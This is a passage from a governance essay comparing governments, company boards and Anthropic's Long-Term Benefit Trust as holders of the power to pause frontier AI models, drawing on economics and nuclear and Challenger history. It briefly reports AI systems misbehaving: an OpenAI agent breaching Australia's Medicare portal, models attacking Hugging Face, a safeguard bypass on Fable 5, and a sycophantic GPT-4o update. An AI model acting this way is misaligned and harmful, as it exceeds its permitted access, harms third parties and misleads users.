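The government had already put pressure on Anthropic for a different purpose. The Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to accept use of their models "for any lawful purpose", but Anthropic sought exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February 2026, after the company refused the Pentagon's terms, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its models. In early March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which also barred defence contractors from using its models in government work. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

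In that dispute the developer wanted tighter limits on its models and the government wanted looser ones. Governments can have good reasons for refusing to let a supplier decide how the armed forces use a product. But a government with the right to stop a model could also use that right to loosen limits, by allowing a release only if the developer removed a safeguard that officials disliked. The developer would then be retraining the model under pressure, which might make it less safe.

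Sacks denied that the June directive had anything to do with the Pentagon dispute. Dean Ball, a former official critical of the administration's treatment of Anthropic, wrote that he couldn't tell whether the directive was aimed at the company or came from extreme concern about national security. Without a published standard or evidence, outsiders have little basis for judging the motive.

This uncertainty makes even honest orders less informative. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous enough to stop. If a government stops 90 percent of the dangerous models and, by mistake, 5 percent of the safe ones, about two thirds of its orders are justified. If the same government stops 30 percent of the safe models made by companies it dislikes, only a quarter of its orders against those companies are justified. Customers and foreign governments that know about the dispute would have good reason to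 doubt the next warning, even if it were correct.

### What governments do not hear about

A government that can act within a day must first learn that something is wrong. In June 2026, the same month as the American directive, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

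During those months, no power to stop the model would have helped Australia. The breach may have been too small to justify a shutdown, but the government could not judge that for itself. Even with earlier notice, it could have done little more than protect its own systems and ask OpenAI or the US government for help, because it had no control over OpenAI's computers.

The United States was better informed in June, though partly by luck. Officials had helped test Fable 5 before its release, yet they acted only after Amazon, which had found a bypass, happened to have a call with the White House. Amazon invests in Anthropic, sells it computing power and develops its own AI models. It may know a great deal, but it has its own reasons for deciding what to report and when.

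### When the state owns the lab

A government that owned the developer could inspect anything and dismiss a manager who refused to stop. That might avoid most of these problems, but economists have found that this easier access also has a drawback.

*Privatization, Information and Incentives*, by David Sappington and Joseph Stiglitz (1987), begins with conditions under which ownership makes no difference. Suppose a government values a finished system at 100, and two firms each expect to build it for 60. The government promises to pay 100 for the system and auctions the right to supply it. Competition pushes the winning bid up to 40. The winner keeps any savings, so it builds the system as cheaply as it can. The government gets the whole gain of 40 without needing to know the firms' costs.

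The scheme needs competing bidders who have similar expectations and can bear the risk of a loss. The government must also be able to define what it is buying and keep its promise to pay. Frontier AI meets these conditions poorly. Few firms could bid, none could pay for a disaster, and nobody can describe in advance everything that would make a model unacceptable. The government will therefore sometimes want to intervene later. Sappington and Stiglitz argue that the main difference between public and private ownership is how hard it is for the government to intervene, and that intervening is easier when the government is the owner.

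Suppose an order to a private lab takes officials 6 units of legal work and political effort, while an order to their own lab takes only 1.

| Intervention | Benefit as officials see it | Would they order a private lab to do it? | Would they order their own lab to do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a clearly dangerous model | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Stop a model that may be dangerous | 4 | No | Yes |
| Change a model to suit the ruling party | 3 | No | Yes |

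Public ownership makes possible both the useful intervention in the second row and the abuse in the third. Officials could promise never to interfere for political reasons, but the promise would be weak because they would lose little by breaking it.

This comparison assumes that private ownership makes intervention difficult. In June 2026 it was fairly easy, because one department could intervene by sending a letter, without asking any other department. Private ownership protects a developer from arbitrary intervention only if the law makes intervention difficult.

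Klaus Schmidt adds in *The Costs and Benefits of Privatization* (1996) that an owner knows more about a firm's costs, which can weaken the owner's threats. Suppose a project is worth 18 to the public and will cost either 10 or 16 to finish. Careful early work costs the manager 1 and raises the chance of the lower cost from 25 to 75 percent. Keeping the project going is worth 3 to the manager.

A government that owns the firm sees the true cost and finishes the project whether that cost is high or low, because the project is worth more than even the higher cost of 16. The manager is therefore sure to keep the project and has no reason to do the early work. If the firm is private, the government can't see the cost. It expects the manager to have done the early work, so it offers only 10, because a three-in-four chance of gaining 8 is better than a certain gain of 2. A firm with the higher cost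 has to abandon the project. The manager now does the early work, because it raises the manager's expected benefit by 1.5 and costs only 1. Private ownership sometimes ends a project that was worth finishing, but the total gain, including the manager's benefit, is 7.25, compared with 6.5 under public ownership.

If the cost in this example is the cost of making a model safe, a state lab that neglected safety early on could expect the government to pay for repairs later. The finished model would still be worth having, so a threat to cancel it would not be believable. A body with the right to stop a model still needs to know how dangerous the model is, but by Schmidt's argument it may be stricter if it knows less about how much money and effort would go to waste.

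Ownership can also give the government more to lose. In the earlier example, a pause was worth $50 billion to society and cost $20 billion. If the government also expected a military advantage from the model that it valued at $40 billion, the pause would cost it $60 billion, and it would probably let the model run. A government that relied on a private lab for the same advantage would have the same reason to let the model run.

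### Nuclear reactors and the space shuttle

From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety, while also producing nuclear weapons. In the mid-1960s it updated an earlier study of what a severe reactor accident might do. The update suggested that the worst case could kill about 45,000 people, up from 3,400 in the original study. The commission did not publish the update, which became public only in 1973.

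Around 1970, small-scale tests in Idaho raised doubts about whether emergency cooling water would reach an overheating reactor. The Atomic Energy Commission responded with interim rules and held long hearings, in which some of its own experts disputed the rules, but it did not halt licensing over the problem. A federal court did more to slow licensing when it ruled in 1971 that the commission's environmental reviews fell short of the law. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), an official history, describes how the conflict between the commission's roles as promoter and regulator of nuclear power became one of its critics' main complaints.

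Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. It gave safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and gave research, promotion and weapons to a separate agency. But after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that the old promotional attitude still influenced the new regulator, many of whose staff had come from its predecessor.

By 1987 the regulator was willing to close a working plant. It received an allegation that control-room operators at Peach Bottom, in Pennsylvania, were sleeping on duty, and about a week later it ordered the owner, Philadelphia Electric, to shut the plant down. One of the two reactors was already out of service for refuelling. Neither restarted until 1989, after the company had replaced senior managers and retrained its operators. An inspection body run by the nuclear industry had criticised the plant for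 years without achieving much. The regulator had the power to force the company to change and did not depend on electricity sales for its income.

Peach Bottom is weaker evidence that a regulator would find out when it needs to act. The regulator kept inspectors at the plant, but it needed a tip to discover that operators were sleeping or inattentive, which it concluded had gone on for at least five months. The US government also needed a tip in 2026.

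A separate regulator is not guaranteed to be firm either. In late 2001 the regulator's staff drafted an order to close the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio for an inspection, but then let the reactor run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The regulator's inspector general concluded that the regulator had delayed largely to limit the owner's financial losses, and that staff had in effect demanded absolute proof of danger before acting.

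NASA, the US space agency, both wanted the space shuttle launches and decided whether they were safe. On January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching Challenger the next morning. Rubber seals in the boosters had been damaged on an earlier launch at 53°F, and the forecast was much colder. NASA managers challenged the advice. Thiokol's managers then talked privately, overruled their engineers and recommended a launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people aboard.

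The presidential commission on the accident found that the officials who made the final decision did not know about the engineers' objection. Nobody had invited a safety specialist to the discussion. At the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, the safety staff worked under the managers whose work they were supposed to check. The engineers also felt they had to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally a launch's supporters had to prove it was safe.

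Diane Vaughan argues in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that NASA and Thiokol had come to accept damage to the seals as normal over several years, and that managers did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. If she is right, a separate safety office with the same data and habits of thought might also have approved the launch. Thiokol was also a private company that depended on a government contract, so the case is only partly one of a state failing to stop itself. NASA strengthened its safety office afterwards, but investigators of the 2003 Columbia accident again found that safety staff lacked independence.

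These cases could mislead, because they are famous partly for having gone wrong, but broader evidence points in the same direction. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro, 2016) compared publicly and privately owned power plants, hospitals and water utilities in the United States. The public ones were more likely to break environmental laws and less likely to be penalized when they did. Even a formally separate regulator seems to find it harder to punish another part of the state than to punish a company.

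### The case for giving a government the power

Governments have a better claim than companies to decide which risks the public should bear, because voters can remove a government and legislators can question its officials. Kessler had to defend the June directive before a House committee about a month after it took effect, and no private board has a similar duty when it lets a model run. Voters cannot judge an order whose evidence and standard are secret, but that is a reason to disclose them more than a reason to leave the decision with a company.

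A government can also stop every developer in its territory at once. In the earlier example, a pause by one firm cost $20 billion but was worth only $10 billion, because rivals carried on and the pause removed only a tenth of the risk. Suppose there are two such firms, and a joint pause would remove half the risk. It would be worth $50 billion and cost $40 billion, so it would be worth ordering even though neither firm should pause alone.

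The argument is weaker if developers abroad do not pause. If the joint pause then removed only 30 percent of the risk, it would be worth $30 billion and would no longer justify its cost. A domestic order also cannot retrieve weights that someone has already published or stolen.

A government is likely to take a wider view of harm than a company's shareholders do, because its citizens include the people whom an accident would injure. But governments tend to overlook harm abroad, so people in other countries have less reason to rely on them. The June directive, for example, put American security first and cut off users in allied countries without consulting their governments. Ministers may also care less about a disaster that would probably happen after they leave office.

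### The case against

Competition with other states may make a government reluctant to stop its most capable models. The more useful a model is in a conflict, the more a government would lose by pausing it, and officials may see falling behind a rival as more dangerous than keeping the model running. Private companies also compete, but they have no armies that depend on the result. The best counterargument is that only governments can negotiate binding limits with each other, which could eventually make pausing less risky for all of them. Until such an agreement exists, rivalry is a strong reason to doubt that a government would stop a model it relied on for defence.

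Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. The Atomic Energy Commission withheld its accident study for years, and the US government has not published its evidence against Fable 5. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since a detailed account of a bypass could help attackers. The members of Congress who wrote to Lutnick proposed a reasonable compromise, a classified meeting to discuss the evidence. A government that refused even that would give people little reason to trust it.

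The objection that a government might use the power for political ends gained more strength in 2026 than any other. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving one political party early access to a new model before an election, or blocking one company's model while approving a competitor's. It has no evidence that either has happened, and it accepts that another administration might have acted similarly against Mythos. It would still let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a vote in Congress to reverse the decision. These safeguards would make abuse harder, but they would also delay some justified orders unless the review came after the model had stopped.

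A government that stops a private developer has at least one well-funded opponent. Anthropic, for example, could publish its objections, test other models and sue, and it did sue the Pentagon. If the state owned the lab, the people who knew most about a bad decision would be government employees, and a secrecy law might prevent them from speaking. There might be no company with both the evidence and the right to sue.

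A separate safety regulator could check a state-owned lab, as the nuclear regulator checks publicly owned power stations, if it had its own staff and budget and if the officials who wanted the model could not dismiss its leaders. But a government can leave development and safety oversight with one agency for a long time, as the United States did with the Atomic Energy Commission. Congress separated the two jobs only for civilian power, and the agencies that made nuclear weapons continued to oversee most of their own safety. In 1989 the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency had to raid Rocky Flats, a government-owned weapons plant in Colorado, to investigate environmental crimes there. A state-owned frontier model with military uses would probably resemble Rocky Flats more than a civilian power station such as Peach Bottom.

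## How would a private board use the power?

A private board can legally stop its company's models, but in practice it leaves most of these decisions to the chief executive. OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed work on new models over safety in 2026. Both delays lasted a matter of weeks and had management's support. There is no well-known case of directors imposing a pause on a chief executive who opposed it. The closest case was in 2023, when OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive and had to take him back within days.

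### Who decides inside the companies

Under OpenAI's current *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 2025, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision to release a model and accepts any remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the same leaders appoint its members for one-year terms, choose its chair and may decide without it. OpenAI notes that the group cannot "filibuster". The company can therefore act quickly when its advisers are slow or divided, but the advisers cannot hold up a release the chief executive wants.

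The board can reverse the chief executive's decision. Its Safety and Security Committee, which sits within the nonprofit that controls the company, also has a more specific power under OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the committee can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. This is a residual right in the strict sense because it does not depend on any threshold. It would not obviously have helped with the attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal test.

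At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees compliance with the company's safety policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to proceed. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) describes one exception. Both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report if the case for proceeding relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risks other developers already pose.

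Requiring more approval for that argument makes sense, since any developer could use it to justify almost anything. But the rule gives management a reason to prefer a different argument. A chief executive needs two votes after admitting that the risk is high and pointing to competitors, but none after concluding that the model is safe enough. Sharma also asks who would ensure that the approvals came before the release.

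Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta, chairs its board and controls about 60 percent of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Meta's directors could order him to stop a model, but he could then vote them out. Anthropic's founders also control a majority of ordinary shareholder votes (50.1 percent), but they cannot use it to replace most of the board.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
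| Who normally decides on a release | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Senior management |
| Who can overrule them | The board, and the nonprofit's safety committee | The board | The board |
| Who chooses most of the directors | The nonprofit | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Zuckerberg, through his votes |

The law gives directors a lot of freedom to pause a model or keep it running. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains that courts rarely second-guess how directors strike this balance, and that only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over it. A board would therefore have little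 to fear from the courts if it paused a profitable model or let a dangerous one run. The people endangered by the model could not sue to enforce the company's purpose.

### The November 2023 crisis at OpenAI

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board belonged to a nonprofit, so no shareholders could vote its members out, and its formal authority was about as strong as a board's can be. The episode is useful evidence about whether directors can uphold an unwelcome decision, although the board did not order anyone to stop training or withdraw a model.

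OpenAI's directors could not sustain their dismissal of Altman. Within a few days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it too, although he had voted for the dismissal. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and the supplier of its computers, said it would hire Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman, and offered jobs to the rest of the staff. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had voted against him left.

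"Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance" calls such employees and suppliers "superstakeholders", because they have a large claim on future profits and provide something the company cannot do without. An ordinary shareholder who dislikes a decision can only sell or complain, but OpenAI's engineers could leave and rebuild the company elsewhere, and Microsoft could give them the computers to do it. Earlier that year, Altman had told an interviewer that Microsoft would effectively paralyse OpenAI's work if it cut off its servers.

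The staff also had a lot of money at stake. They had expected to sell some of their shares, but after the dismissal outside investors began to withdraw and considered valuing the company's equity at zero. Once Altman was back, the sale went ahead at a valuation of $80 billion, nearly three times the previous year's. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter describes its account of motives as speculative. Many employees may simply have trusted Altman more than directors who had explained so little.

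A rough calculation shows why the threat was so effective. Suppose a board is considering the pause from the earlier example, which would bring the public a net gain of $30 billion if the staff stay. If they leave for a competitor that continues the same work, the pause prevents no harm and destroys a company worth $80 billion. The board should then order the pause only if it puts the chance of a mass resignation below about 27 percent. Employees can therefore deter the pause by making the board believe the chance is higher than that, even if they don't want to leave.

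A law firm hired by OpenAI to review the dismissal later found that a breakdown in trust had led to it, not concerns about safety. OpenAI published only a summary of the review. According to that summary, the directors had acted within their authority and had not expected to destabilise the company, but they had not held a full inquiry or warned the main people affected. The exact causes are still disputed. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said the aim had been to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission.

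Staff would not necessarily revolt against a pause. A two-week halt threatens their shares much less than the loss of a popular leader does, and engineers who are worried about a model might welcome it. No comparable revolt followed when OpenAI stopped a stage of training for two weeks in August 2026, but management itself wanted that halt. Stopping a model would be harder if the directors wanted to and the chief executive did not. The events of 2023 suggest that the directors would first need evidence they could show to the staff, someone ready to run the company, and some assurance that its computer supplier would not help the other side.

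### Amoral drift

A company can also gradually lose its willingness to stop a model, without any crisis. This might happen through "amoral drift", which Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales describe in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017) as the tendency of public companies to give up social commitments even when their shareholders care about them.

Suppose a company has a million shares, each worth $100 and each belonging to a different person. A bidder offers $105 a share and plans to run the company in a way that will do $20 million of harm to others. The shareholders would gain $5 million in total, so a single owner who cared about the harm as much as about money would refuse.

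A shareholder with one share faces a different choice. If the others sell and she does not, her share will be worth $100, so refusing costs her $5. Her share has perhaps a one in ten million chance of deciding the outcome, so the expected harm from selling is only $2. She sells, and so does everyone who reasons the same way. Directors who foresee such a bid may adopt the harmful strategy first, to keep their jobs. Hart and Zingales add that many directors wrongly believe they have a legal duty to maximise the value of the shares, which has the same effect even without a bidder.

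Hart and Zingales suggest taking power away from dispersed shareholders, for example through shares with unequal votes or a board like a charitable foundation's. OpenAI and Anthropic both adopted versions of these remedies. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter objects that the companies were protecting themselves against the wrong people, since the pressure in 2023 came from employees and a supplier; restricting shareholders' votes does not stop engineers from resigning.

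Competition can produce the same drift. In *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) point out that ordinary for-profit rivals can raise money more easily and pay engineers more. Even engineers who worry about the risks want to work on the most advanced systems. A cautious developer may therefore have to behave more like its rivals to keep its staff and investors, and each concession can look reasonable at the time.

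The chapter predicts that these companies' governance arrangements will keep failing to prevent drift. That seems too strong, because the prediction rests mainly on one episode at one company, and both companies have since accepted delays for safety. On the other hand, the chapter treats pressure from traditional shareholders as almost non-existent, which was more accurate when both companies were private. Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026. Its founders' votes make a hostile takeover unlikely, but its managers now have a daily share price to consider.

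A founder with most of the votes decides the outcome and cannot feel that someone else is responsible. By Hart and Zingales's argument, a founder who cares about harm should therefore be more willing to prevent it than a million small shareholders would be. But the founder often also has more money and reputation invested in the company than anyone else. Outsiders would have to rely on the founder's character and would have no way to correct a mistake.

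### What a delay costs the company

The longer a company waits to stop a model, the more other people will have planned around it. The first such plans are computing contracts, which a pause in training does not cancel. In November 2025 Altman put OpenAI's computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Spread evenly, that would be about $43 billion every 90 days, although the spending was due to rise over time and suppliers might agree to postpone some of it.

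Customers who build products on a model add to the pressure, and so do individual users. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from the ChatGPT menu. Many users objected, some because they had come to rely on GPT-4o for company or emotional support. Within about a day, Altman promised to bring it back for paying subscribers, and OpenAI soon did. The company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, after two weeks' notice. By then, according to OpenAI, only 0.1 percent of users were choosing it each day.

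The reversal shows how quickly users can change a company's mind. It does not show that OpenAI would restore a model it believed to be unsafe, because OpenAI had wanted to simplify its product and had not claimed that GPT-4o was dangerous. Later in 2025 several families sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged their relatives to harm themselves, which OpenAI disputes. If the directors had wanted to withdraw the model to prevent such harm, they would have faced the same protests, and the users most attached to it might have been among those at greatest risk.

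OpenAI's second attempt suggests that a company can reduce this pressure by giving notice and letting users move to a replacement first. That works for an ordinary retirement but not for an emergency. A government order is easier to defend to customers because the company can truthfully say it has no choice. Anthropic could not have restored Fable 5 in June 2026 just because users were angry.

Sharma proposes that boards find out what a delay would cost before they approve a launch. The finance director would model a 90-day delay and report which computing bills would continue, what the company would owe its customers, and what would happen to its cash, its forecasts and its executives' pay. Sharma presents the 90 days as a stress test, not as the right length for every pause.

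Suppose a company expects a new model to bring in $50 million a day and pays $30 million a day for the computers reserved for it. A 90-day delay would forgo $4.5 billion of revenue, and the company would still owe $2.7 billion for computing. With $2 billion of spare cash, it would run out after 67 days; with $6 billion, it could last 200. The board would have the same legal right to order the delay in either case, but in the first, the company's managers would know that it could not complete the delay without borrowing.

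The test takes little effort and seems worth doing. But it leaves out what developers probably fear most, losing ground to a rival, and a company could pass it easily and still never pause. Sharma would therefore add two requirements. The company should settle in advance who can impose a pause, what must change before work resumes and who can override the decision, with reasons on record before any release. Executives who bypass the rules should also face clear consequences, because otherwise a manager might reasonably expect the board to forgive a successful launch.

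### Restraint and retreat at Anthropic

Anthropic's conduct in 2026 can support either side of the argument about private boards. In April it limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model with dangerous hacking abilities, to selected organisations. No regulator required this, and it presumably cost Anthropic revenue, so it is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up revenue for safety.

The restraint was also limited. Anthropic kept using the model and developing more capable ones. Two months later it released Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Restricting who can use a model addresses the risk that criminals will misuse it, but does much less about a model that misbehaves inside the company or in a trusted customer's systems.

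Two months before that restriction, Anthropic had weakened its promise to pause. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, the company had committed to stop developing and deploying models if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place before they reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped this commitment in Version 3.0, dated February 24, 2026. It also turned some of the stricter safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, which it would try to advance but did not promise to follow if other companies did not.

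Williams and Freund set out the company's reasons in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic argued that if it slowed down while others did not, less responsible developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a new level, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

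The first argument is the same as the earlier calculation in which a pause by one firm removed only a tenth of the risk and was not worthwhile. The argument is reasonable, but anyone who accepts it should not expect a private board to stop a model while its rivals carry on. The second argument is also plausible, and it holds for any threshold that a company applies to itself. Anthropic chose to relax the consequence of reaching the threshold, though it could have let an outsider decide when a model had reached it.

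The old promise always had an exception. In the first version, it applied in an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless competitor, and the second version widened it to cover any rival that was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI has a similar clause, which lets it lower its own requirements if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must say publicly that it is doing so, must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and must remain more protective than the other developer.

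Williams and Freund at first disliked the change but later became more positive about it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they thought it better to admit this than to keep a promise the company would not honour. They also valued the regular reports on the risks of public and internal models and the public list of safety goals that replaced the promise. But they noted that Anthropic still sets those goals and judges its own progress, and that admitting to a high risk in a published report would cause much less alarm than breaking a promise to pause.

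Their last point seems the most important. A promise to pause works partly because breaking it would be embarrassing, and it gives staff a reason to finish the safeguards on time. A promise with exceptions can still have some of these effects. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards when it dropped the promise, so the change did not make its current models less safe. But it weakened the pressure to have better safeguards ready for later models.

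In April, with version 3.1, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy did not require it. That is very close to the definition of a residual control right. The company had moved the decision to pause from an imperfect written rule to its managers' judgement.

The new arrangement was soon tested. On November 10 Anthropic announced in a filing for its share sale that it had met the revised policy's threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. It based this on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that a day earlier the company had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are consistent because the earlier one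 was about a single model and the later one was about the direction of the company's research.

Under the revised policy, meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to pursuing the relevant goals on its public list, which it says are not "hard commitments". Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to pause if it lacked the safeguards for that level, unless it used the exception. It is unclear whether it would have had to pause in November, because it never clearly defined the safeguards for the highest levels.

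Anthropic also lost some trust because of the February change. Williams and Freund report complaints that the company had made its promise to pause look more binding than it was. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that by late November the company faced growing criticism from the AI safety community, once its closest ally.

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the first and largest stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. When OpenAI paused in August,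 Anthropic said that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

So Anthropic paused even though no rule required it, which counts against the view that removing the commitment made a pause very unlikely. The pause may have been a response to the criticism, to the company's own evidence or to both. Outsiders cannot tell which, and they could not have predicted the pause. The company alone will decide whether January is soon enough to resume.

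It is also unclear how much the delay cost. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. Investors may have thought that six weeks hardly mattered, or that a careful company would have fewer expensive accidents, but one day's share price is weak evidence for either. If short delays are this cheap, boards have little excuse for refusing them. Still, a company's willingness to order a cheap pause is little evidence that it would order one costing $20 billion.

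OpenAI seems to have sacrificed more when it paused in August. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", and its new monitoring requires extra computing power equal to roughly 20 percent of the computing power being monitored. Astra reached its first users a few weeks late, and OpenAI at first limited it to a small group that included the US government, according to Fortune (2026). But OpenAI had unusually strong reasons to act because it had just suffered a public disaster. A board would find it harder to stop a model before anything had gone wrong.

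### How strong is the case for boards?

The main argument for leaving the decision with the company is that its engineers see how a model behaves during training, months before any regulator could. A manager can also stop a training run or an internal test with a message to the staff on duty, whereas no American AI law lets an official stop either.

Companies can also stop part of a model's activity. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI halted the riskiest work in its research clusters and reviewed each task before letting it resume. It also prioritised moving safety research into a more secure environment. The US government's directive of June 2026 was much cruder, because it cut off everyone, including people using the models for defence.

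But engineers are closer to the facts than directors are. Toner said in 2024 that OpenAI's board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Directors usually meet a few times a year and depend on the chief executive for much of what they know, so a board can lack information nearly as much as a ministry does. The OpenAI nonprofit's committee can demand reports from management, which helps, but it has to know what to ask for.

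Being close to the facts also does not guarantee good judgement. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company went ahead because other tests and users' reactions were favourable. It began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release. The same pattern appeared on a larger scale on June 27, 2026, when OpenAI staff identified the test behind an alarm and let the test continue.

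Both episodes suggest that companies act quickly once they have decided to stop, and that most of the delay comes before the decision. OpenAI took more than three weeks from the June 27 alarm to the shutdown, but only a few days to halt the whole family of models once it understood what they had done. The US government took little more than a day in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw two models. A company's advantage in speed is therefore that it could notice a problem earlier, and it loses that advantage if its staff have reasons not to look for problems or not to tell the board.

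Even a well-informed and willing board can stop only its own company's models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes Amodei's announcement as continuing the argument for slowing AI development that he began in September. In it, he called for laws covering every frontier developer, so he evidently does not expect pauses by individual companies to be enough.

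## Would a hybrid trust use the power better?

A hybrid trust could be more willing than a company board to stop a model, because its members need not profit from keeping the model running. But it may have to act through the company's directors. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can replace most of the company's directors but cannot order a pause itself. A committee of OpenAI's nonprofit can halt a release directly, but many of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the board of the company they supervise. There is no public record of either body stopping a model that management wanted to run.

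### What Anthropic's trust controls

Anthropic created the trust in 2023. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company says it wanted its directors to have a reason to balance investors' interests against the public's when a decision would have effects far beyond the company. Most trusts benefit particular people, who can go to court if the trustees neglect them. Anthropic's is a "purpose trust", according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), so its trustees pursue a goal and no ordinary beneficiary can sue them for neglecting it.

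The trust has five seats. The trustees hold no equity in the company, serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four people who held seats in late October 2026: Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government.

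Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. That seems fair, because the four trustees have plenty of experience of difficult decisions, but none is mainly an AI researcher. They would need someone else to explain what a model's strange behaviour meant.

The trust's power comes from a single share. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on October 26 before listing its stock, describes five classes of shares.

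| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | The trust | Electing and removing four of the seven directors | None |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the other three directors | None |
| A | Public investors, the co-founders and others | The remaining 49.9% | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |
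| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

Public investors cannot outvote the founders, however many shares they buy. But if most of the founders can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders' votes. The Class F share lapses once the founders' holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days, while Class T has no end date. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that after Class F lapses, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which would slow down anyone trying to take over the board.

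The trust can lose its majority on the board by failing to fill a seat. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an analysis of the charter in force before the listing, found that one of the trust's four seats had been vacant since a director resigned in May, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders. Under that charter, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks a tie unless he has a conflict of interest. A vote on whether to pause a model could therefore have ended three to three, with Amodei deciding.

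According to Sharma, the new charter also requires additional approval for one of the four seats the trust fills, and employees appear to give that approval through their Class E shares. This check is sensible if the worry is that trustees will appoint someone hostile to the company. But if the trust wanted a firm majority for an unpopular pause, the fourth vote might depend on the staff whose work the pause would stop.

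### Does the investor failsafe survive?

From the beginning, the trust had an investor failsafe that lets a large majority of shareholders end or change its powers. Anthropic did not publish the details. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that the company had therefore never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The charter allowed Class T stock to be converted into ordinary shares only with the trust's consent, so loops inferred that any way of overriding the trust had to be in the trust agreement, which was still private in early October.

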